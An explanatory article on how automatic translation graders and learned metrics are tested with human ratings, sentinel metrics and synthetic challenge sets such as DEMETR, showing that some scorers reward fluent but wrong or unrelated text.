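# Synthetic challenge sets for automatic graders: why learned scorers miss fluent but wrong text

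## How automatic graders score text, and how the graders are tested

An automatic grader is a program that scores or ranks text. Machine translation researchers have relied on graders since the early 2000s because rating every output by hand is slow and expensive, and developers now also use them on summaries and chatbot answers. Many of today's graders are trained models, and some of these give high scores to text that reads well but has nothing to do with the source, leaves part of it out or repeats it. To find such failures, researchers build synthetic challenge sets by damaging good texts in known ways, then check whether the grader scores the undamaged versions higher.

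Most of this work, and most of its vocabulary, comes from translation. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs shared tasks in which teams from universities and companies use their own graders to score the same translations, so their results can be compared.

A single German sentence can show how the graders differ. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a translation grader from Google, gives the sentence "Damit können doppelt so viele Studierende ausgebildet werden wie bisher" with the English translation "In that way, twice as many students can be educated as before." A human translation or model answer used for comparison, like this one, is called a reference, and the text being graded is called the candidate. Suppose the candidate is "This allows twice as many students to be trained as before", a good translation in slightly different words.

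### What each kind of grader takes in and gives back

The oldest method still in wide use counts shared words. BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures what share of a candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) also occur in a reference, then lowers the score if the candidate is too short (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The full score combines runs of one to four words, but single words are enough to show the idea. Seven of the candidate's eleven words, or 64%, appear in the reference. An unrelated sentence that Juraska and colleagues pair with the same source, "She booked a return flight and went home the next day", shares no word with the reference and gets zero.

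That is the right answer, but BLEU reaches it crudely, by counting shared words. "This doubles the number of student places" is a loose but fair translation that also shares no words with the reference, so BLEU cannot distinguish it from the sentence about the flight.

Learned metrics were meant to solve this. A learned metric is a model that researchers train to predict human ratings of a text, most often of a translation. MetricX-24 takes the source, the candidate and the reference as one string, with a label before each part, and returns a number from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Its developers trained it to minimise the mean squared error

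$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(S(x_i)-r_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a rated example, $r_i$ its human rating and $S(x_i)$ the model's score. The sum runs over rated examples only. If a kind of bad text never occurs among them, nothing in the formula fixes its score, and the model's output depends on how it generalises from everything else.

A reference-free metric, also called quality estimation (QE), takes only the source and the candidate. It can score text that has no reference, and *REBEAL* (2026), a study of metrics and flawed references, notes that QE scores stay the same whether the reference is clean or contaminated. But the metric has to match meaning across two languages without a second English text for comparison. Some versions compare candidates instead of scoring them. *PEAR* (2026) describes one that takes a source and two candidates and predicts which candidate is better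 and by how much.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score, compare or check outputs. It needs no training on ratings. Lavie and colleagues had twelve such models score translations using one fixed prompt with no examples. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), the judge is given two translations of one source, labelled A and B, with instructions to say which is better and to disregard their labels, order and length.

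A reward model is a grader whose score developers use to train another model, so a learned metric or a judge can serve as one. The usual kind for chatbots takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one, minimising $-\log\sigma(S(\text{chosen})-S(\text{rejected}))$, where $S$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's.

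### What human raters record

Learned metrics are trained on human annotations, so what the annotators record matters. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the annotation task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the candidate translation "I don't speak Spanish!"

Under direct assessment (DA), a rater gives the candidate one number from 0 to 100. Here it might be 25, with no record of why. DA is quick and needs no specialists, but its scores vary a lot between raters. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier evidence that DA favours fluency (how natural the text sounds) over adequacy (how much of the meaning survives). A metric trained on such ratings could well learn the same bias. DA also provides most of the language coverage. Juraska and colleagues had DA ratings for nearly 50 language pairs, and trained on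 the more careful MQM ratings for four.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a penalty. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that WMT research commonly uses. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment (the sentence or short paragraph being scored) gets 25 points if it is too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the scale runs from 0 to 25, and lower is better. If an annotator treats "I" for "we" and "Spanish" for "Italian" as major errors and the exclamation mark as minor punctuation, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1.

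Error span annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced, sits between the two. The annotator marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. In the illustration by Lavie and colleagues, the Italian example gets 25. ESA's separate overall score is useful because adding up the marks can count one mistake twice. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The annotator marked this single mistake twice because it affected two words, and gave the translation an overall score of 70.

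In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that showing three at a time worked best. Even then, two professional translators who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average, so the human scores that researchers use to test graders are themselves fairly inconsistent.

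### Agreement with raters, and what it leaves out

Testing a grader is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means measuring agreement with human ratings. At the segment level, researchers count how often the grader and the raters agree on which of two translations of the same source is better, or that the two are tied. At the system level, they average each translation system's segment scores and compare the grader's ranking of the systems with the raters' ranking. Kocmi and colleagues had 13 systems, which make 78 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowered agreement by 1.28 percentage points.

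WMT has refined both measures. Soft pairwise accuracy, the system-level measure in 2025 and 2026, accounts for how certain each difference between systems is. For segments, the 2026 task used a correlation called Pairwise Difference Pearson, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models. Both measures still depend on the outputs that raters happened to see.

Those outputs are mostly decent. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, average MQM penalties ranged from 0.75 for the best human translation to 2.99 for the weakest machine system, whereas the flight sentence should get 25. Suppose one translation in a thousand is unrelated to its source. A grader could misjudge all of these translations and still rank first. About 0.2% of segment-level pairs would contain one, so getting every such pair wrong would lower the grader's agreement by at most 0.2 percentage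 points. At the system level, these translations would add 0.025 to a system's average penalty, while the best and worst machine systems in that dataset differ by almost a point.

Juraska and colleagues trained one version of MetricX-24 on human ratings alone. On English–German data from WMT's 2023 task, it ranked every pair of systems in the same order as the raters did. But the same model scored a real translation better than an empty string in only 51% of cases.

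Lavie and colleagues' results point to a second problem, which is that a respectable segment-level score does not prove that a grader uses the source. One metric they tested, sentinel-cand, scores the candidate without seeing the source or a reference, so it cannot detect an unrelated translation. Yet across the 14 language pairs with references, its segment-level agreement with raters was 0.494, against 0.489 for GPT-4.1 as a judge and 0.484 for CometKiwi, an established reference-free metric. (Chance agreement is not 0.5 here, because a tie is a third possible outcome.) This is probably because clumsy sentences and wrong sentences tend to be the same ones in real output, so fluency alone predicts ratings moderately well. These results call for some caution, because the 2025 test used unusually hard, long texts, and simple overlap metrics also did surprisingly well on it. At the system level,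 GPT-4.1 was far ahead of sentinel-cand, at 0.849 against 0.572.

### Challenge sets and challenge accuracy

When the failures of interest are rare in real output, researchers can create examples of them. A challenge set is a test set that researchers build to expose one or more specific weaknesses, not to sample typical outputs. Many challenge sets consist of minimal pairs, which are two candidates that differ in one controlled way, so that one is known to be worse. The sample item in WMT's instructions for challenge-set builders is a Czech headline about stars' "attempts" with two German candidates that differ in one word. One has "Versuche" (attempts), as the reference does, and the other has "Auftritte" (appearances).

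No human rating is necessary, because the construction itself settles which candidate should win. For $N$ pairs and a grader $S$ whose higher scores mean better text,

$$\text{challenge accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\times\bigl(\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{good})>S(\text{damaged})\bigr).$$

For graders on the MQM scale, where lower is better, the sign flips.

A random scorer picks the undamaged version in about 50% of pairs. With 100 pairs, its result falls between 40% and 60% about nineteen times in twenty; with 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to roughly 47% to 53%. A result near 50% can mean that the score carries no usable information about which version is damaged, or that the scorer is always right on one half of the set and always wrong on the other.

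A challenge accuracy well below 50% can mean that the grader systematically scores the damaged text higher, which makes it worse than random choice for selecting outputs. It can also result from ties, because a pair counts as correct only if the undamaged text scores strictly higher. This matters for judges that score in round numbers, since they tie more often. A judge that gets 40 pairs right, ties 40 and gets 20 wrong has a challenge accuracy of 40%, although it chose correctly in two thirds of the pairs it scored differently. Papers should therefore report the number of ties alongside the accuracy.

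### Four ways to damage one translation

The table shows four kinds of damage to the candidate from the start of the section. The penalties are the MQM-scale labels that Juraska and colleagues assign to each kind. The last column gives the number of single words shared with the reference, counting each word at most as often as it appears there, as BLEU does.

| Damage | Candidate | Penalty (0–25) | Shared words |
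|---|---|---|---|
| None | This allows twice as many students to be trained as before. | none | 7 of 11 |
| Unrelated but fluent | She booked a return flight and went home the next day. | 25 | 0 of 11 |
| Cut short | This allows twice as many students | 5 to 25 | 4 of 6 |
| Written twice | This allows twice as many students to be trained as before. This allows twice as many students to be trained as before. | 25 | 7 of 22 |
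| Final full stop missing | This allows twice as many students to be trained as before | 1 | 7 of 11 |

A good grader should give the flight sentence its lowest score, however fluent the English is. It can detect the error by comparing the sentence with either the source or the reference. A grader that relies mainly on fluency will score the sentence about as highly as the correct translation.

The shortened version is an undertranslation, which here means a translation that leaves out part of the source (some datasets use the word for a translation that is too general). It deserves a large penalty because it omits the training, but every remaining word is correct, so there is no wrong word to find. Human annotators have the same problem, and Kocmi and colleagues had to add a special tag for omissions because the candidate contains nothing to highlight. Word counting alone scores the shortened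 version higher than the full candidate, since the fraction of shared words rises from 64% to 67%. BLEU's length penalty corrects this. For a candidate of $c$ words and a longer reference of $r$ words, BLEU multiplies the score by $e^{1-r/c}$. The shortened version has 6 words and the reference has 12, so the factor is 0.37, which lowers the score from 67% to about 25%. The full candidate's score falls only from 64% to 58%.

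Duplication is the reverse case. The translation appears twice, so nothing is missing or mistranslated, and a grader that checks only whether the source's meaning is present will find no error. The text is unusable as it stands and should score well below the original, though how far below is a matter of opinion. Juraska and colleagues' recipe assigns a score of 25, but the duplicated sentence they print as an example has a score of 15.

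The penalty for a missing full stop should be very small, because the meaning is intact and a one-line script can fix the error. Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors a weight of 0.1 for these reasons, which makes an unrelated sentence 250 times as bad. Juraska and colleagues' label of 1 is harsher, but still makes an unrelated sentence 25 times as bad. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as losing the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error.

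Challenge accuracy ignores this weighting. A grader that misses only the full stop scores 75% on these four pairs, and so does one that misses only the flight sentence, although the first mistake is fine for most purposes and the second is dangerous. Results therefore need a breakdown by type of damage. They should preferably also include the size of the score drop, because a grader that gives the good translation 95 and the flight sentence 94 still passes the pair. Juraska and colleagues measured both accuracy and average score differences, perhaps for this reason.

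### Where challenge sets came from

Challenge sets are older than learned metrics. Developers of translation systems have long written test suites, which are collections of sentences that each test one difficulty, such as agreement or idioms. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster applied this approach to neural translation in 2017. The same year, Rico Sennrich paired correct translations with versions that contained one inserted error and checked which of the two a translation model assigned a higher probability. Later tests of graders use nearly the same format. WMT still runs test suites for translation systems, now in their eighth consecutive year (WMT, 2026).

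Two papers from 2020 brought the approach to language models more broadly. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which a dataset's makers create by slightly editing its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model that has learned a shortcut keeps giving the old answer. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList borrowed from software testing. Among other things, it distinguished between edits that should leave a model's output unchanged and edits that should change it in a known direction. Damaging a translation is an edit of the second kind, since the score should fall.

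WMT started its subtask for challenge sets in 2022, inspired by "Build It, Break It", a contest that Ettinger and colleagues organised in 2017. DEMETR and ACES, two large sets of deliberately damaged translations, also appeared in 2022. In the subtask, teams called Breakers write difficult examples, teams called Builders run their graders on them without knowing the intended answers, and the Breakers analyse the scores. These scores do not affect the official ranking, which WMT (2026) bases on correlation with human judgements.

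## 2019 to 2021: learned metrics replace word counting, and some are found to reward fluency

Translation researchers knew long before 2019 that counting shared words was a poor measure of quality, but many kept doing it. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. They found that an increasing number based their conclusions only on differences in BLEU, a word-counting metric, without human evaluation or significance tests. Over the same decade, other researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better.

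BLEU's weakness with paraphrases mattered more as translation systems improved. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) notes that overlap metrics match human ratings especially poorly when the systems being compared are about equally good. By then, language models such as Google's BERT had made it possible to compare words by meaning. They turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning in its sentence, so "trained" and "educated" can count as close.

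BERTScore, from 2019, uses these embeddings directly. It pairs words in the candidate with similar words in the reference and adds up the similarities. It is only partly a learned metric because it uses no human ratings. BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, were trained on such ratings. BLEURT compares the candidate with the reference only, while COMET also uses the source. Lavie and colleagues describe the 2022 version of COMET as predicting a DA score from embeddings of all three texts.

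### BLEURT and its 6.5 million altered sentences

For their tests on WMT's 2017 data, Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 rated translations to train on, which is very little for a large neural network. So they added a stage between BERT's ordinary training and the training on ratings. For this stage, they automatically altered 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia to make about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version.

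They altered the text in three ways. First, they blanked out up to 15 words and filled the gaps with BERT, which changes the words but keeps the sentence fluent. Second, they translated the sentence into another language and back, which mostly yields paraphrases and some realistic mistakes. Third, they randomly deleted words from about 30% of the resulting sentences, removing from a few words to nearly all.

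No person rated these pairs. BLEURT learned to predict nine automatic signals for each one:

- scores from BLEU, from ROUGE (another overlap metric) and from BERTScore
- four probabilities, from translation models, that one sentence is a round-trip translation of the other
- a classifier's verdict on whether the original entails the altered version, contradicts it or does neither
- a flag for whether the alteration came from round-trip translation

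Only the last stage, on human ratings, taught the model what a "good" score was.

Sellam and colleagues wanted a metric that would work on new systems and subjects, and they say they optimised the scheme for generality. Their purpose differed from that of training a grader on damaged text, though the methods look much alike. They deleted words partly to prepare BLEURT for truncated or empty outputs, but no label marked a truncated sentence as bad, and their experiments measured agreement with human ratings, not whether BLEURT caught truncation.

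On the 2017 data, BLEURT agreed with raters more closely than BLEU or BERTScore did. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (which compares how two sets of scores order pairs and runs from −1 to 1), was 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU, 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.625 for BLEURT. Without training on the altered sentences, BLEURT averaged 0.598. The altered sentences helped much less on the 2019 data, where there were 147,691 ratings to train on, raising agreement from 0.332 to 0.338.

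BLEURT was also trained on bad translations and tested on good ones, to imitate a metric that falls behind as systems improve. Without the altered sentences, its agreement with human ratings soon fell below BLEU's. With them, it stayed ahead of both BLEU and BERTScore except at the most extreme setting, where the training set was 11.9% of its original size. So a learned metric can fail badly on a range of quality that its training ratings do not cover, and synthetic examples can prevent much of that loss in agreement.

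### One side of the translation is enough

Unlike BLEURT, quality estimators did not have two English sentences to compare, yet by 2019 they seemed to be doing well. A combination of pre-trained language models dominated that year's WMT quality estimation task.

Sun, Guzmán and Specia argued in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (2020) that this success was overestimated. They gave estimators only the source or only the translation, and found that the estimators could still do very well on the standard datasets.

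An estimator that receives only the source can at most learn which sentences are hard to translate. One that receives only the translation can learn to recognize clumsy English, but not whether the English has the right meaning. Sun and colleagues also found that the ratings were heavily skewed towards good scores and that certain words tended to occur with high or low ratings, patterns that a model could also learn.

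A partial-input experiment tests the data. It shows that a model can achieve a good correlation without comparing the two sides, but it doesn't show that a model with access to both ignores one of them. Showing that required changing the translation and measuring how the score changed.

### Edits that change the meaning and edits that do not

Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) tested five quality estimators in *Pushing the Right Buttons*. They took 3,550 translations that human raters had scored highly, all machine-translated into English from Russian, Romanian, Estonian, Sinhala or Nepali. They then applied six kinds of edit that should preserve the meaning, such as removing punctuation or replacing "the" with another determiner, and eight that should change it, such as deleting "not" or a content word. A good estimator should lower its score much more for the edits that change the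 meaning.

On average the strongest estimator, MonoTransQuest, did. For Russian its mean score was 0.81 on the original translations, 0.78 after harmless edits and 0.66 after harmful ones. For Romanian the figures were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.74. But the averages hid some serious misses. Deleting negation or swapping words for their antonyms lowered the score about as little as the harmless edits did. Omitting or adding a word also had only a small effect. (Omissions would later trouble language-model judges too.)

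In a news sentence tested by Kanojia and colleagues, a man named Blackwood says he "had not intended to offend Buddhism". MonoTransQuest gave the translation 0.83. Removing "not", which reverses the meaning, lowered the score only to 0.82, and replacing the whole translation with the untranslated Russian source left it at 0.83. In a Romanian example, random determiners ("In such 2014 European Parliamentary elections") lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69, although the meaning was still clear. These are single sentences, and each language pair had its own trained model, but the contrast is consistent with a preference for fluency.

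The averages may even flatter the estimators. Several of the meaning-changing edits also wreck the English. One turns "widespread outrage" into "widespread Ferris". A model that judged only fluency would lower its score for that as well, so the overall drop of 0.15 for Russian is not all evidence of attention to meaning. Deleting "not" is a cleaner test because the result is usually still a normal sentence. (For Nepali, only four sentences contained a negation, so that result means nothing.)

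MonoTransQuest probably misses copied source sentences for a separate reason. It builds on a multilingual model that places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language, and a copy has the same meaning as its source. Kanojia and colleagues suggest that the estimator would need training examples of copying to learn that it is an error. OpenKiwi, an older and generally weaker estimator, was good at catching copies from Sinhala and Nepali. It has separate vocabularies for the source and target languages, so a copied source appears as a string of unknown words.

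Kanojia and colleagues also found that, for most language pairs, estimators that separated harmful from harmless edits more clearly correlated better with human ratings. This gives some support to ordinary meta-evaluation, but the five estimators differed so much in quality that they were not hard to rank, and the best of them still missed the deleted "not".

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, used human ratings to judge how far a metric's score should fall when a text is altered. They wrote 34 templates for altering text in six tasks, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and image captioning. Some templates aim to damage one quality and spare the rest. Changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", for example, damages only factual accuracy. Other templates, such as replacing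 "delicious" with "tasty", should not change the score. Human raters scored the altered texts, and Sai and colleagues compared the change in human scores with the change in each metric's score.

This is a better design than checking only the direction of the change, because a metric can fail by reacting too little or too much. Across 25 metrics, the changes in metric scores often didn't match the changes in human scores, even for simple edits. In most of the tasks, no metric correlated well with human ratings on every quality. Many of the 25 were overlap metrics or had been built for other purposes, so their failures are weak evidence about fluency bias in particular.

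### Why a learned metric might reward fluency

Researchers have offered several explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Rated data contain few catastrophic outputs.** This is well supported. Sun and colleagues found that quality estimation data are skewed towards good scores, and the MQM averages in the previous section show the same skew. There is also some experimental evidence that this scarcity causes the failures. The BLEURT experiment shows that a gap in the range of ratings can ruin a metric, although there the missing translations were the good ones. Juraska and colleagues later ran the direct test for MetricX-24, adding catastrophic examples to the training data to see whether the failures went away.

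Weaker evidence comes from how metrics behave on bad translations. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) cites research by Takahashi and colleagues in which metrics correlated less with human scores when those scores were low. This may partly be a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when scores span a narrow range.

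Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, point out that developers typically test new metrics at WMT only on high-quality systems. They used early versions of a Japanese–Chinese translation model, saved before it had learned much, to get output ranging from gibberish to mediocre. Three metrics had trouble ranking the worst systems, and one of them, UvA-MT, scored near-total nonsense about as high as WMT's submitted translations. (The metrics scored the two groups in pieces of different length, so the comparison is rough.)

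A shortage of bad examples among the human ratings cannot explain UvA-MT's failure, however, because UvA-MT uses no human ratings. Its score is the average likelihood that a language model assigns to the words of the translation. A more likely reason is that early translation models often repeat themselves, and language models tend to assign very high likelihood to repeated words.

**Translations rated as more fluent also tend to be rated as more adequate.** Sai and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Banchs and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.69 between human ratings of fluency and adequacy, which means either rating accounts for about 48% of the variation in the other. Sai and colleagues take this correlation as a justification for WMT's practice of asking raters for a single overall score. The correlation also makes fluency a useful clue for a model that has to predict that score.

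Researchers have measured the correlation, but its effect on metrics is only plausible. A proper test would train the same metric on two sets of ratings, one with the correlation and one in which fluent errors are as common as clumsy ones. BLEURT's gap-filling produced fluent sentences with the wrong words. But Sellam and colleagues tested the contribution of each training signal, not of each kind of alteration, so we cannot tell from their results whether those sentences reduced BLEURT's bias toward fluency.

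**A model can lower its training loss without comparing source and candidate.** Suppose that, of 100 translations rated on the MQM scale, 79 are fluent and accurate, with a penalty of 1 each. Another 20 are clumsy and inaccurate, and the last is fluent but inaccurate. These 21 have a penalty of 11 each. The table compares the mean squared error of three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Fluent, accurate (79) | Clumsy, inaccurate (20) | Fluent, inaccurate (1) | Mean squared error |
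|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everything | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Fluency only | 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Comparison with the source | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The fluency rule removes 94% of the error without using the source. Learning to compare two languages is much harder and removes only the remaining 6%. Real ratings are also noisy. A random spread of one point in raters' scores would add 1.0 to the error in every row, about as much as the comparison removes.

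Under the fluency rule, the sentence about the return flight from the previous section would get 1.1, when it should get 25. But if the one fluent error among the 100 were an unrelated sentence with a penalty of 25, the best fluency-only rule would have an error of 5.7 instead of 0.99, because squaring gives large misses more weight. So the first and third explanations work together, because the shortcut adds little error when the examples that would expose it are rare.

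### The sentinel metrics

Researchers have tested the last explanation most directly. Sun and colleagues' experiments already supported it for quality estimation. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to WMT's main comparison of metrics. They trained three "sentinels", one that receives only the candidate (the sentinel-cand of the previous section), one that receives only the source and one that receives only the reference. All three use the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa and were trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022, first DA and then MQM. A high rank for any sentinel means that the test is flawed.

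The candidate-only sentinel ranked tenth on WMT's 2023 data. Its average segment-level agreement was 0.626, compared with 0.622 for both COMET and BLEURT-20 (a later version of BLEURT) and 0.697 for the best metric.

Perrella and colleagues traced much of this to how WMT calculated one of its correlations. WMT pooled all the translations, so a metric could improve its correlation by giving lower scores to translations of long, difficult sentences, which usually have more errors. That advantage disappeared when they calculated the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings for Chinese–English.

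| Grader | All translations pooled | Within each source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (learned metric) | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 as a judge) | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it must get zero in the second column. The candidate-only sentinel's result is more informative, because it lost about two thirds of its correlation. Fluency differs between translations of the same source, so a sentinel that relied mostly on fluency should have kept much of its correlation. Much of what learned metrics pick up from the candidate alone may therefore be length or difficulty rather than fluency.

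Full metrics may take the same shortcuts. Four learned metrics beat all the sentinels on the pooled data, but all four correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel than with the human raters. XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation was 0.750 with the sentinel and 0.650 with the raters. It also almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, though raters had judged many of those perfect or nearly so. However, Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics and sentinels share much of their design and training data, which would make their scores similar anyway. Tests that swap in unrelated text, as researchers did with the reference-free COMET-QE in 2022, give more direct evidence.

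WMT has since adopted the within-source comparison for segments and runs sentinels as baselines. The sentinels' ranks still depend on the measure. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares four measures on WMT's 2024 data, and the candidate-only sentinel ranks from 6th to 16th across them.

At WMT25 the source-only sentinel did as poorly as expected. Lavie and colleagues report a segment-level agreement of 0.193, roughly what a grader gets by calling every pair a tie, and 0.509 at the system level, where it cannot tell systems apart. The candidate-only sentinel beat CometKiwi narrowly at the segment level, as noted in the previous section, and by 0.533 to 0.505 on the average of both levels. On the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, it beat CometKiwi by 0.542 to 0.501.

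CometKiwi's poor result could have come partly from translation systems that developers had tuned to score well on metrics like it. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level comparison without the systems likely to have been tuned this way. CometKiwi improved only from 0.526 to 0.551, while the candidate-only sentinel rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any grader. Tuning may have given those systems' output the surface features that learned metrics score highly, which would have distorted the sentinel's scores most because its only input is the translation.

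Lavie and colleagues also checked how well each grader could identify catastrophic translations, those that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of catastrophes caught with the share of flags that were correct. For English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, a second human rater reached 86%, Claude 4 reached 73%, CometKiwi 55% and the candidate-only sentinel 32%. On the other five language pairs in the analysis, CometKiwi's lead over the sentinel was never more than four points, so access to the source helped it very little there. A small gap is to be expected on some pairs, because some of those failures, such as output in the wrong language, are visible without the source.

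## 2022: large sets of deliberately damaged translations

Two large challenge sets from 2022 can show which errors a particular metric misses, because their makers sorted the pairs by type of damage. The sentinel experiments cannot show this. For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) altered translations into English in 35 ways and checked the results by hand. For *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) relied more on automatic methods and covered many more languages and kinds of error.

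### Building DEMETR

Karpinska and colleagues began with 100 sentences in each of ten languages: French, Italian, Spanish, German, Czech, Polish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Half came from WMT test sets and half from FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences. Each had a human reference translation of 15 to 25 words. The researchers ran the sentences through Google Translate, read every result, and edited or replaced any that contained a critical error. This gave them 1,000 reasonable English translations, each with its source and reference.

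They then altered each translation in as many of the 35 ways as possible. Some changes didn't apply to every sentence, such as removing a name, so the total is about 31,000 examples rather than 35,000. Language-processing tools and handwritten rules made most of the changes, and people corrected the results. People made the subtler changes by hand, such as replacing a word with one that is slightly too general. Each altered version should form a minimal pair with the original.

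The changes are also meant to be plausible. A wrong month number stays between 1 and 12, and a name is replaced with another of the same kind, so the television host Stephen Colbert becomes John Oliver.

Karpinska and colleagues graded the damage by severity:

- Thirteen kinds are minor, such as a misspelling, a repeated word or a missing final full stop.
- Six are major, such as a word left in the source language or a missing prepositional phrase.
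- Ten are critical, such as a wrong number, a reversed negation or a missing subject.
- Two, a wrong function word and a missing adjective or adverb, range from minor to major.
- Four are baselines: an empty string, an unrelated sentence, the same words in random order, and the human reference. The last of these is not damage at all, and a metric that sees the reference should give it the top score.

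Unlike Kanojia and colleagues' test, DEMETR contains no harmless edits, so a metric that lowered its score for any change, even a good synonym, would do very well on it. A trustworthy metric needs high accuracy on DEMETR, but high accuracy is far from enough to show that a metric is trustworthy, so low accuracy is more informative.

### Unrelated sentences and missing full stops

The table shows challenge accuracy for five of the 14 metrics that Karpinska and colleagues tested. PRISM uses a translation model to score how probable the candidate is as a paraphrase of the reference. Its reference-free version, PRISM-QE, scores how probable the candidate is as a translation of the source. COMET-QE is the reference-free version of COMET.

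| Damage | BLEU | COMET | PRISM | COMET-QE | PRISM-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
| Words in random order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last word repeated once | 93.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Prepositional phrase missing | 79.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| Word too general | 69.5% | 91.2% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 94.4% |
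| All kinds | 78.70% | 94.83% | 98.92% | 85.16% | 97.63% |

Learned metrics did much better overall than metrics that count overlapping words, such as BLEU and ROUGE-2. BLEU often gives the original and damaged translations the same score, which counts as a failure. This happens when one word is replaced with another and neither is in the reference. ROUGE-2 ignores punctuation, so it also produced ties when the final punctuation was missing, and got 0% on that test.

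The first row shows the most important failure. COMET-QE was barely better than chance at telling a translation from an unrelated sentence, with accuracy close to 50% in all ten languages. One of these pairs replaces a sentence about duty-free goods from Central America with one about a rugby team. Yet COMET-QE caught every sentence with shuffled words and nearly every repeated word. This pattern would be expected from a grader that mostly measures fluency, because shuffling and repetition spoil the English, while the rugby sentence is good English.

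BLEU, the crudest of the five metrics, caught every unrelated sentence because it compares the translation with a reference. COMET also caught them all. Karpinska and colleagues used versions of COMET and COMET-QE from the same year, both trained on MQM ratings, so the most obvious difference between them is that COMET uses a reference.

However, a metric can detect unrelated sentences without a reference. PRISM-QE caught 94.8% of them, and its accuracy on DEMETR fell noticeably only for Hindi, a language missing from its translation model's training data. PRISM-QE was trained on translations rather than human ratings. An unrelated sentence is an improbable translation of the source even if it is fluent, so the score has to depend on the source.

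However, PRISM-QE scored the human reference above the machine translation in only 14.3% of cases. The machine translations had been manually checked and may sometimes have been better, but probably not that often. Translation models tend to assign high probability to machine-translated text. All of DEMETR's undamaged candidates are machine translations, which may inflate PRISM-QE's results.

COMET-QE also scored translations higher without their final full stop 88% of the time, whereas PRISM-QE never did. This error is less serious than COMET-QE's result for unrelated sentences, even though accuracy was 12% here and 55.6% there. The reason is how far the scores moved, which accuracy doesn't measure.

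### How far the score falls

Different metrics use different scales, so a drop of 0.1 may be large for one and trivial for another. Karpinska and colleagues therefore divided each drop by the drop that the same metric gives for an empty string:

$$z=\frac{S(\text{good})-S(\text{damaged})}{S(\text{good})-S(\text{empty})}.$$

They calculated this ratio for every example and averaged the results for each kind of damage. A value of 0 means the damage did not change the score, and 1 means it lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation would.

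Suppose a metric gives 0.80 to "This allows twice as many students to be trained as before" and 0.20 to an empty string. It gives 0.77 if "twice" becomes "three times", and 0.65 if the last word is repeated. The ratio of each drop to the empty string's drop is 0.03/0.60 = 0.05 for the wrong number and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for the repeated word. The metric passes both pairs because it scores the undamaged sentence higher, but it penalizes the harmless repetition five times as much as the wrong number.

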